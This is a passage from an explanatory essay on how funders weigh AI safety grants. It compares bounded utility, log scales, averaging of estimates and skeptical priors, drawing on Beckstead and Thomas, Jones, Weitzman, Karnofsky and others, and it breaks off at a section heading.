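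The campaign grant dominates the research grant even without background uncertainty, because it gives humanity a higher overall chance of the same future. The research grant makes an ordinary future more likely, while the quality grant makes an excellent one more likely, so neither of these two dominates the other unless the background uncertainty is roughly as large as the value of the future. Below that level, a funder may choose either, even though the quality grant has nine times the expected value.

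## Bounded utility

Bounded utility limits how much any outcome can count, however good it is. It keeps every outcome, including the unlikely ones that a probability threshold would drop. AI safety grants still rank above the near-term grant unless the limit is extremely low, but whether the quality grant ranks first or last depends on the limit.

### What the scale k means

A common bounded function is

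u(N) = 1 − e^(−N/k)

Here N is the number of life-years in the future, and k is a number of life-years that the funder chooses. Utility, u(N), is 0 if humanity dies out now and approaches a ceiling of 1 as N grows. A future of k life-years reaches 63% of the ceiling, and a future of 5k reaches more than 99%. Doubling the number of life-years almost doubles utility when N is well below k, but adds almost nothing when N is far above k. The funder still ranks grants by an average, but averages u(N) instead of N.

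A funder can find its k by considering a gamble. A coin flip between immediate extinction and an unlimited future has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as 0.69k life-years for certain. With k = 10^12, a funder would be indifferent between the coin flip and a certain 87 more years for a population of 8 billion, followed by extinction. With k = 10^33, the certain future would have to be about seven times the long value to match the coin flip.

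### The example grants under different ceilings

The table shows how much each grant adds to expected utility at the long value. The research grant, for example, adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of moving from u(0) to u(10^32). Each column has its own scale, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Grant | k = 10^12 | k = 10^32 | k = 2 × 10^32 | k = 10^33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10^-5 | 6.3 × 10^-6 | 3.9 × 10^-6 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
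| Campaign | 2 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 7.9 × 10^-6 | 1.9 × 10^-6 |
| Quality | about 0 | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 6.0 × 10^-6 | 5.4 × 10^-6 |
| Near-term | at most 10^-7 | at most 10^-27 | at most 5 × 10^-28 | at most 10^-28 |

With k = 10^33, the quality grant is worth 5.6 times as much as the research grant, compared with nine times for a risk-neutral funder. The quality grant falls behind the campaign grant once k is below about 2.5 times the long value, and behind the research grant below about 1.4 times, so lowering k by less than half can move it from first place to third. With k = 10^12 it comes last, because an ordinary future already reaches the utility ceiling and a better one adds no utility. The research organisation Forethought has studied the choice between helping humanity survive and improving the future it gets. Under bounded utility, that choice depends on how k compares with the size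 of the future, and nobody knows either number to within a factor of two.

The campaign grant is worth twice as much as the research grant in every column because the utility of the future cancels out, as its value in life-years did.

A ceiling can change the sign of the campaign grant's score if the campaign's chance of backfiring depends on the size of the future. In the earlier example, the campaign succeeded whenever the short value was true and backfired whenever the long value was true, which made it harmful for a risk-neutral funder. Its score is still negative with k = 10^12, at −1.6 × 10^-5, but becomes positive with k = 10^11, at 1.8 × 10^-5, because saving the short future is then almost as good as saving the long one.

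A ceiling on utility does little to make the near-term grant competitive with the research grant. Even if all 100,000 of its life-years count in full, the near-term grant beats the research grant only when k is below 10^10. A funder with a ceiling that low would have to consider keeping everyone alive for another four years 96% as good as saving the entire future.

The ceiling stops the estimate from depending on the largest figures. With k = 10^12, replacing the short value with the long one makes the research grant 3.7 times as valuable, rather than 3 × 10^20 times. For the estimator who was 90% sure that the future holds between 10^10 and 10^50 life-years, raising the top of that range to 10^60 greatly inflated the mean, but it raises the average utility of survival only from 93% to 94% of the ceiling. Simulations also converge, and ten million draws would usually put the research grant's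 score within about 10% of the right answer.

### The world's total or the donor's difference

A funder must also decide whether N measures the total value of the world or only the difference its own grant makes.

If N is the world's total, the near-term grant gets nearly all of its score from worlds where humanity dies out soon, while the total is still low. If humanity survives, the total is so far above k = 10^12 that another 100,000 life-years add practically nothing. With an extinction risk of 10%, the grant scores about 10^-8. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations faked them. Under a bounded view, an action that benefits a few people if the theory is true may be better than one that benefits everyone alive if it is false. A ceiling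 can therefore favor the kind of long shot that funders often adopt it to avoid.

Distant and past lives cause more trouble, because they are part of the total even though no grant can affect them. Under a different bounded function, N/(N + k) with k = 10^32, the research grant is worth about a fifth more than the quality grant. Now suppose astronomers discover that a civilisation in another galaxy enjoyed 10^33 life-years before it vanished. Adding those life-years to the total makes the quality grant 4.7 times as valuable as the research grant, although neither grant has changed.

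The exponential function avoids this reversal. Adding any unrelated amount to the total reduces every grant's gain by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. But Beckstead and Thomas prove that no bounded view avoids the problem when distant lives are correlated with the outcome of a choice. Suppose a distant galaxy might contain 40k good life-years. A first option would create a trillion times that many life-years here, but only if the distant ones exist. A second would create 40k life-years here, only if the distant ones do not exist, and with a ten-trillionth of the probability. The exponential function favours the second option, because if the distant lives exist, utility is already so close to its ceiling that the enormous gain can add only 4 × 10^-18.

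If utility depends only on the difference the donor makes, distant lives no longer affect the scores, and the ranking of the grants changes too. With k = 10^12, the quality grant now ties with the research grant at 10^-5, because differences of nine long futures and of one both reach the ceiling. If the funder values losses symmetrically with gains, the campaign grant still scores 2 × 10^-5.

When donors apply a bound to the difference their own grants make, two donors can value the same outcome differently even if they agree on all the facts and on everyone's welfare. Suppose one donor's grant saves humanity from extinction. Measured from extinction, an ordinary future already reaches the upper bound, so this donor sees no reason to prefer an excellent one. But a donor whose grant could only improve an already secure future would value the step from ordinary to excellent at almost the maximum.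 Greaves and colleagues have separately criticized valuing only the difference one makes, and Beckstead and Thomas note that the objections in that critique apply to every bounded view of this kind.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Wilkinson used a chain of small steps, from a certain benefit to a long shot, to argue for accepting fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas use a similar chain to show that every response to the problem is unattractive. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21.

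Any theory that ranks such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

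The proof starts with a theory that is not timid, which means that any small drop in probability can be offset by some increase in the prize. A finite number of such drops takes the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the original certainty, which makes the theory reckless. For anyone who maximises expected utility, being reckless means having no ceiling on utility, like the risk-neutral funder, and being timid means having one, like the funder with k = 10^12.

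Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is worse than it looks. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it to save 10,000 lives in 99% of winning draws and 999 in the rest seems a clear improvement. So does a second change that again saves ten times as many lives in most winning draws and one fewer in the rest. After 1,000 such changes, a win almost always saves 10^1003 lives and occasionally saves nobody. A timid theory can rank this final version no higher than the original raffle. It must then reject at least one change that saves ten times as many lives in most winning draws and one fewer in the rest.

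Bounded utility can also imply extreme risk aversion at ordinary odds. If ten billion years of happy life bring a person's utility almost to the ceiling, they should refuse a coin toss that would either extend that happy life to 10^80 years or add one second to an hour of misery.

Recklessness has its own problem, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. They imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite benefits are impossible, but who still spend almost all their resources looking for one when they could have built a utopia. The obsession might change little about what people do today, because helping civilisation survive and flourish is probably also the best way to pursue infinite benefits. But the main reason to prevent a catastrophe would be to preserve the chance of an infinite benefit.

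A funder who is mostly confident that utility has a ceiling can still be reckless. Suppose it puts 99% weight on the exponential function with k = 10^12 and 1% on plain life-years, scaled so that the first life-year counts the same on both views. At the long value, the research grant gets about 10^7 life-years' worth of value from the bounded view and 10^25 from the unbounded one. The unbounded view therefore determines the ranking, despite its 1% weight, and the quality grant returns to first place. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens for any weight above zero on the unbounded view, if the funder maximises expected utility across theories and always prefers what all of them prefer. They treat this as a possible objection to handling moral uncertainty that way. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

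They do not resolve the paradox. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they say that becoming more open to doing so would be a fair response to their arguments.

### Whether a ceiling is a requirement of consistency

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give a different argument against unlimited utility, which does not depend on whether long shots feel wrong. Their character Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Because the average prize is infinite, Lin values the ticket at more than any finite sum. Someone in another town offers $100 and an identical ticket for a separate game in exchange for Lin's ticket. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes, but then learns that the other ticket has won $16. Lin still values the original ticket at more than any finite sum, so Lin refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer.

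The same thing would have happened whatever the other ticket had won. Lin therefore violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if one option is at least as good as another under every possible answer to some question, and better under at least one, it is better overall. The version for questions with finitely many answers is a foundation of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting that version apply equally when a question has infinitely many answers. These reasons include not choosing a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another and not paying to avoid information.

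An AI safety funder does not have to play a game to be in Lin's position. If the constant risk per century is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, the average value of survival is infinite. Whatever the risk turned out to be, a risk-neutral funder would find the future worth less than it had thought.

Ordinary bounded utility avoids the problem, but Russell and Isaacs show that it is slightly stricter than consistency requires. Someone can consistently rank one kind of good as infinitely better than another, but the principle forbids an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the one before when measured from the same starting point.

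Russell and Isaacs doubt their own conclusion. They repeat an objection from the philosopher Vann McGee that if utility has a ceiling, a person should give up a thousand years of bliss for a chocolate bar today, provided the bliss would start far enough in the future. They find that preference strange and say they are "not sure what to think". Even if their conclusion is right, the argument supports only the claim that some ceiling exists. A funder could satisfy the principle by setting k = 10^1000 and still rank the four grants exactly as risk neutrality does.

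### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Economists have long used ceilings, but usually on the benefit of consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) examines how much extinction risk a society should accept if AI makes it much richer. Jones's later paper instead estimates how much to spend on safety.

In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year that society uses it. Society should keep going until

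value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. As people get richer, staying alive becomes worth more to them relative to further growth. How fast that happens depends on the shape of the utility function.

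Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no ceiling. The ratio rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Society accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time. Economists describe steeper curves with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility, and any coefficient above 1 gives utility a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2, society stops using the AI after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher, and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, it accepts a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under any of these three coefficients.

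Jones's other model treats extinction as a one-time risk when AI is adopted. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
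| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the value of consumption has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. With a coefficient of 2, the best possible year scores 7 on a scale where a typical American year today scores 6 and death scores 0, so a typical American already has most of what consumption can offer. Longer lives can justify much more risk, because Jones's ceiling limits the value of each year but not the number of years. Putting more weight on the distant future widens this difference. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

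Jones's ceiling therefore limits the quality grant but not the long value, which is large because it includes so many life-years. If a year can be at most a sixth better than it is now, no amount of wealth can make a future of the same length and population ten times as valuable. If the quality grant improved lives only by raising consumption, it would be worth at most a sixth as much as the research grant. Under log utility, the tenfold improvement is possible in principle, but people would have to consume about 3 × 10^23 times as much as they do today.

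*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends this work to AI that takes control from humans and then either serves them or destroys them. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction under log utility. The limit falls to 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5 and to about 0.001% when it is 2. When risk aversion is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the takeover under log utility only if extinction comes at least 42 years later. The minimum delay rises to 196 years when risk aversion is 1.5 and 379 years when it is 2.

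Jones and Growiec and Prettner use the same kind of utility function, but at a risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit on acceptable risk is thousands of times higher. Most of the gap comes from how close they place present-day people to maximum utility. Jones calibrates the curve to what Americans pay to avoid a risk of death, which puts them at 86% of the maximum. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 2, this puts people at 99.998% of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing to their utility. Replacing 47,000 with Jones's equivalent figure of 7 raises the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model from 0.001% to about 8%.

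Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They also warn that a person's attitude to spreading consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should take. The models can be used to judge whether AI is worth the danger, but not to choose between safety grants. The campaign and research grants reduce the same danger, so their relative cost-effectiveness is the same at every coefficient.

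### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Utility can also have no lower limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. A simplified version uses the utility function −1/c, where c is consumption. Each tenfold fall in consumption then makes the loss about ten times as large. If each tenfold fall is also ten times less likely than the last, the expected loss is infinite, for the same reason that a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 has no finite mean. Weitzman's own case is more severe. People have to estimate how variable the climate is from limited data, and their uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. A society that took the result literally would give up almost all its present consumption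 to secure a little more for the future.

The theorem requires consumption to come arbitrarily close to zero with no limit on the loss. Weitzman kept the loss finite with a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price small risks of death. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007). The parameter sets how bad the worst outcome can be, so any finite value gives a finite answer, but the answer grows without limit as the parameter does. It plays the same role as k and has the same drawback, since the evidence for it comes from small risks to individuals rather than from the end of civilisation.

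The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the distribution has very heavy tails and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. Nordhaus also thought the unlimited loss implausible, since it would commit society to spending almost everything it has on removing a tiny chance of any such catastrophe, including an asteroid strike. In a symposium that also included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophic uncertainty than to the technical details.

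If a funder measures only future life-years, there is a natural limit to how bad extinction can be, because a future can't contain fewer than zero life-years. Jones's models also have this limit, since they give death a utility of zero. A future full of suffering has no such limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of capping how bad an outcome can be, because additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A funder that used such a cap would see almost no difference between a vast dystopia and one ten times as large, so it would pay almost nothing to turn the larger into the smaller.

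## Log scales

Funders and researchers use logarithms in four ways. They can value outcomes by their logarithms, score causes by orders of magnitude, average the logarithms of several estimates, or assume that every doubling of spending produces the same additional benefit. Only some of these uses weaken the influence of very large figures. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1 million is 6. Natural logarithms, written ln, are about 2.3 times as large.

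### Log utility

Open Philanthropy values income with log utility, so each tenfold increase in a person's income adds the same amount of value. If someone's income rises by a fraction x, Open Philanthropy values the gain at $50,000 × ln(1 + x). Doubling an income is worth about $35,000, and multiplying it by a thousand is worth about ten times as much. The formula reduces the value of large gains to one person but not the value of helping many people, so it would do little to reduce estimates of long-term value.

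A funder could apply the logarithm to the whole future instead. A plain logarithm won't work, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make any reduction in extinction risk infinitely valuable. A usable version is

u(N) = ln(1 + N/k)

where N is the number of future life-years and k is again the funder's chosen scale. The table uses k = 10^12.

| Grant | Added utility at the short value | Added utility at the long value |
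|---|---|---|
| Research | 2.8 × 10^-6 | 4.6 × 10^-4 |
| Campaign | 5.6 × 10^-6 | 9.2 × 10^-4 |
| Quality | 0 | 2.3 × 10^-5 |
| Near-term | at most 10^-7 | at most 10^-7 |

Under the log function, replacing the short value with the long one makes the research grant about 166 times as valuable. The same change makes it 3 × 10^20 times as valuable to a risk-neutral funder and 3.7 times as valuable under the exponential function with the same k. The quality grant falls to third place at the long value because survival adds 46 units of utility, while making the future ten times as valuable adds only 2.3 more.

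Log utility also handles most heavy-tailed distributions. For the estimator who was 90% sure that the future holds between 10^10 and 10^50 life-years, raising the top of the range to 10^60 increases the average utility of survival by about 28%. If the constant risk per century is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%, the average number of life-years is infinite, but the average utility equals that of about three centuries at today's population.

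But log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can still make up for any tiny probability of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. When N is far above k, offsetting a tenfold drop in probability requires raising N/k to roughly the tenth power. A grant with a thousandth of the research grant's chance of success would match it if the future at stake held about 10^20,012 life-years. No physical theory supports such a figure, but the stranger in Pascal's mugging can promise it.

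### Scoring by orders of magnitude

The best-known scoring system of this kind is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which the career-advice organisation uses to compare causes. It divides the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

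These are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each gets a score, and two extra points mean a tenfold difference.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | 0.0000001% | 16, for 10% |
| Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort | 0.01% | 8, for 100% |
| Neglectedness: current spending per year | $100 billion | 12, for $100,000 or less |

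Suppose that solving AI safety would lower extinction risk by 10 percentage points, that the field spends $1 billion a year, and that doubling this spending would solve 1% of the problem. The scores are 16, 4 and 4, for a total of 24. Multiplying the original figures gives 10 basis points per $1 billion, the same rate as the research grant. Adding exact scores always gives the same ranking as multiplying the figures, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so exact scores do not limit the effect of a very large value.

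This equivalence requires factors that multiply to give cost-effectiveness. 80,000 Hours previously judged solvability qualitatively, then redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. The equivalence also requires equal weights, because giving scale double weight squares it in the product. A commenter on *Weighted factor models consider using the geometric mean* points out that averaging the logarithms of factors ranks options in the same order as taking the factors' geometric mean.

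Rounding can change rankings. The research grant scores 8 for scale and the campaign grant scores 8.6. The published table has steps of two points, so a scorer who picks the nearest row would give both an 8. Rounding three factors to whole points can shift the gap between two causes by up to 3 points, a factor of about 32. 80,000 Hours treats gaps of 3 points or less as close calls and has reasonable confidence in gaps of at least 4.

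The scores for extinction risk look moderate because the table treats one basis point of risk as equal to 10 million healthy life-years a year. If those benefits last 20 years, the implied value of the future is 2 × 10^12 life-years, about six times the short value. At the long value, a basis point would score about 49 for scale instead of 10, far above the table's maximum of 16. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. It also doubts its own results when one problem comes out 10,000 times as pressing as another, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

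### Averaging logarithms

Averaging the logarithms of several estimates and converting back gives their geometric mean. Using this more typical value instead of the ordinary average can change the ranking of AI safety grants.

Suppose one evaluator thinks a grant costs $10 million per basis point and another thinks it costs $1 billion. Their estimates are then 100 and 1 basis points per $1 billion. The table shows three ways to combine them, and what happens when a third evaluator gives an extreme figure.

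| What the funder averages | Two estimates | With a third of $100,000 | With a third of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 50.5 | 3,367 | 33.7 |
| Logarithms | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Costs | 2 | 3 | 0.00003 |

Averaging effects is right for a funder with a fixed budget that thinks one of the evaluators is correct but doesn't know which. If it spends $1 billion, it has an even chance of removing 100 basis points or 1, so it should expect to remove 50.5. Averaging costs gives $505 million per basis point, which is what a funder should expect to pay if it has promised to buy one basis point at any price, but few funders have promised that. An average of costs also becomes extremely large when some estimates of the effect are close to zero, as NunoSempere's did for technical research.

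The geometric mean is right for estimating a typical value when the evaluators are making noisy measurements of the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same answer whether the funder starts from costs or effects. But a risk-neutral funder needs the expected value. If the evaluators' errors are independent and lognormal, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the funder has no other information, the median is 10 basis points per $1 billion and the expected value is about 38.

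A funder comparing this grant with the campaign grant, which removes 20 basis points per $1 billion, would prefer this grant if it used the arithmetic mean of the effects and the campaign grant if it used the geometric mean.

St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, warns that people who score causes on a log scale can accidentally average the scores instead of scoring the average. In one example, a factor has a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million. The average is about 101 million, which scores 16 on the 80,000 Hours scale. Averaging the two possibilities' scores instead gives 12.6, which corresponds to about 2 million. That is 3.4 points too low, or a factor of 50, so the mistake underrates causes with a small chance of a very large benefit.

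Scores can also obscure correlations between inputs. St Jules suggests that more powerful AI might make the problem both larger and harder to solve, in which case adding the scores would overstate the benefit.

### What forecasters have learned about combining estimates

Forecasters disagree about a similar choice when they combine probabilities. Many of them average the log odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For probabilities as small as a grant's effect on extinction risk, this is almost the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2% by averaging log odds and 5.5% by ordinary averaging.

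*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging experts' probabilities directly. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is about 97%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but then an outcome's probability depends on whether anyone asked the experts about the others. The essay also argues that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit, and that decisions depend on probabilities rather than their logarithms.

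The evidence from forecasting favours averaging log odds over averaging probabilities. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who check the same developing evidence at different random times. Experts who check later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence, and it did better in the simulation. The commenter says it also does better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

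Another commenter describes nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look well worth buying. One overconfident evaluator could mislead AI safety funders in the same way. A funder that suspects an evaluator is overconfident can give that evaluator less weight and still average the estimated effects rather than their logarithms.

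The Metaculus results show which method predicts events best, but a funder has to decide how to spend a fixed budget. Estimates of basis points per dollar also have no such track record. A third commenter suggests averaging the quantity one cares about, which for a risk-neutral funder is the risk removed.

### Grants that may do nothing or cause harm

Zero and negative numbers have no finite logarithm, and AI safety grants often have zero or negative effects. The research grant almost always makes no difference, so the average logarithm of its outcomes is minus infinity, and the average is the same for a grant with a hundred times its effect. Medians have a similar problem, because the median outcome of the research, campaign and quality grants is zero.

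If a funder measures changes in risk instead of outcomes, a log scale works for the research grant, which always removes 0.1 basis points. It doesn't work for the campaign grant, which has an even chance of raising risk by 0.6 basis points, because a negative reduction has no logarithm. If the funder left that case out, it would estimate that the campaign removes a full basis point, five times its true average. Combining evaluators' estimates with a geometric mean can also fail, because the result is zero if one evaluator thinks a grant achieves nothing, even if nine others think it is excellent.

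St Jules recommends averaging first and then taking the logarithm. The campaign grant's average reduction of 0.2 basis points is positive, so it has a logarithm. A grant with a negative average has no logarithm, but a funder should reject it anyway. St Jules adds that if undefined scores don't come up in practice, people may not be seriously considering harm.

Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities uses signed logarithms to include harmful projects on a log scale. It applies them after calculating each project's average or risk-weighted value. A project worth 100 units per $1,000 appears as 2, and one worth −1,000 appears as −3. Values between −1 and 1 appear as roughly zero. Scenario 12, a project that Duffy considers implausible, scores 3.8 for a risk-neutral funder and −3.5 under one form of risk aversion.

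Log scales work well for displaying results, but not for further calculation. Suppose a project has an even chance of scoring 3.8 or −3.5. Averaging the scores gives 0.15, which makes the project look as if it does almost nothing. The underlying values are about 6,300 and −3,200, which average more than 1,500. The unit also affects which projects appear to have roughly zero value. One shrimp welfare project is worth 0.5 healthy life-years per $1,000, so the table shows it as roughly zero. Per $1 million, it would score 2.7. Duffy also warns that projects labelled 2 and 1 may differ only fourfold, because their values could be 200 and 50.

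### Logarithmic returns to funding

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of total spending achieves the same additional amount, so the next dollar does half as much good after each doubling. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern for causes. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy describing grantmaking returns as "logarithmic by default".

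The same essay shows which mix of opportunities produces this pattern. Suppose funders take the best opportunities first, and the amount they can spend at cost-effectiveness x or better is proportional to x^(−α). Then

effect of the next dollar ∝ (total spending)^(−1/α)

Returns are logarithmic when α is 1, so funders can spend ten times as much if they accept a tenth of the cost-effectiveness on the next dollar. Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell uses an exponent of −0.375 instead of −1, so a tenfold increase in spending leaves the next dollar 42% as effective as before. Neither curve can hold down to zero spending, because the first dollar would be infinitely effective.

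Diminishing returns can offset a moderate lead in cost-effectiveness, but not an astronomical one. Suppose AI safety has logarithmic returns, total spending so far is $1 billion, and the next grant is as cost-effective as the research grant. At the short value, AI safety's 32-fold lead over the near-term grant would disappear once total spending reached $32 billion. At the long value, spending would have to grow by a factor of 10^22 to eliminate the lead.

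Rethink Priorities' fund model allocates money in steps of $2 million and multiplies each fund's cost-effectiveness by a factor that shrinks as the fund receives more. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a 100-fold drop after $100 million, which would reduce a score of 10^31 to 10^29. GiveWell scores about 20,000, so a risk-neutral donor's money would move there only because the model stops funding a recipient whose factor reaches zero.

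Logarithmic returns can also change which AI safety grant is the best one to make next. If campaigns and research both have logarithmic returns, and the campaign grant starts out twice as cost-effective as the research grant, the two become equally cost-effective once funders double total spending on campaigns and leave research spending unchanged.

Falling returns also make a large funder cautious about risking its budget. *Concave and convex altruism* describes the opposite case, in which returns increase and a donor might do more good on average by betting everything at roulette. With logarithmic returns, a funder that supplies all of a field's money should refuse an even chance of doubling its budget or losing 60% of it, although the bet would raise the budget by 20% on average. If the funder is risk-neutral about outcomes, it should still value the campaign grant's even chance of removing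 1 basis point or adding 0.6, because every basis point is worth the same.

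## A skeptical prior on large estimates

A funder with a skeptical prior starts from its belief about how effective typical grants are, and moves toward the estimate for a particular grant only as far as the evidence allows. Truncation, thresholds, ceilings and log scales change how much of an estimate counts, but a funder using them can still take the estimate itself at face value. A skeptical prior narrows the gap in estimated cost-effectiveness between AI safety and malaria nets. The size of the change depends on how common extremely effective grants are, which nobody has the data to measure.

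### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the best-known case for a skeptical prior in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors multiplied a string of rough guesses and treated the product as a donation's expected value because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky objected that this gives a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement.

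Online ratings have a similar problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

For charities, the likely size of the error takes the place of the number of reviews. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Suppose that the value of grants follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that an estimate x has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation s. Then

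adjusted estimate = (m ÷ σ² + x ÷ s²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ² + 1 ÷ s²)

If the prior has mean m = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 9.9 when the standard deviation of its error is 0.1, to 5 when it is 1, and to 0.1 when it is 10.

Karnofsky used the formula to answer Pascal's mugging. Extravagant claims tend to rest on very rough estimates. If the error is as large as the estimate, x, the adjusted value is x ÷ (1 + x²), which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. Above an estimate of 1, the adjusted value falls as the stranger promises more. By contrast, multiplying the estimate by 0.01%, to allow for a 99.99% chance that it is wrong, gives a figure that still grows without limit as the estimate grows.

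Independent evidence can bring the adjusted value closer to a large estimate, because averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. Raising the adjusted value from 0.1 to 5 would take 100 independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10. Karnofsky therefore puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In a later post, GiveWell recommended examining charities from as many angles as possible when information is poor.

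Karnofsky did not want funders to apply the formula mechanically, because people can reasonably disagree about which other grants to compare a grant with. Amodei agreed that the formula's main use was to show why rough estimates mislead. Ord replied that these points are objections to calculating expected value badly, not to maximising it. Later, at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky preferred to divide the budget rather than rely on a single calculation.

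### The optimizer's curse

Funders make the problem worse by choosing the grants with the highest estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options that are all worth zero, and whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2. The highest estimate overstates its option's value by less, on average, when the options differ in value. This result still held after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007.

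Suppose a funder compares 30 proposals that all actually cost $100 million per basis point, and its estimates have errors of one order of magnitude. The best-looking proposal will typically appear to cost about $1 million per basis point, which makes it seem about 100 times as cost-effective as it is. Fields with rougher estimates will produce more of these apparent bargains.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust every estimate towards a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this can change which option ranks first as well as lower expectations. But if all the options have the same prior and the same size of error, they all move towards the prior by the same proportion and their order stays the same.

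Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) criticises this remedy because a funder using it has to know the distribution of true values and the size of its own errors, which may be harder than judging the grants.

### How the shape of the prior decides the result

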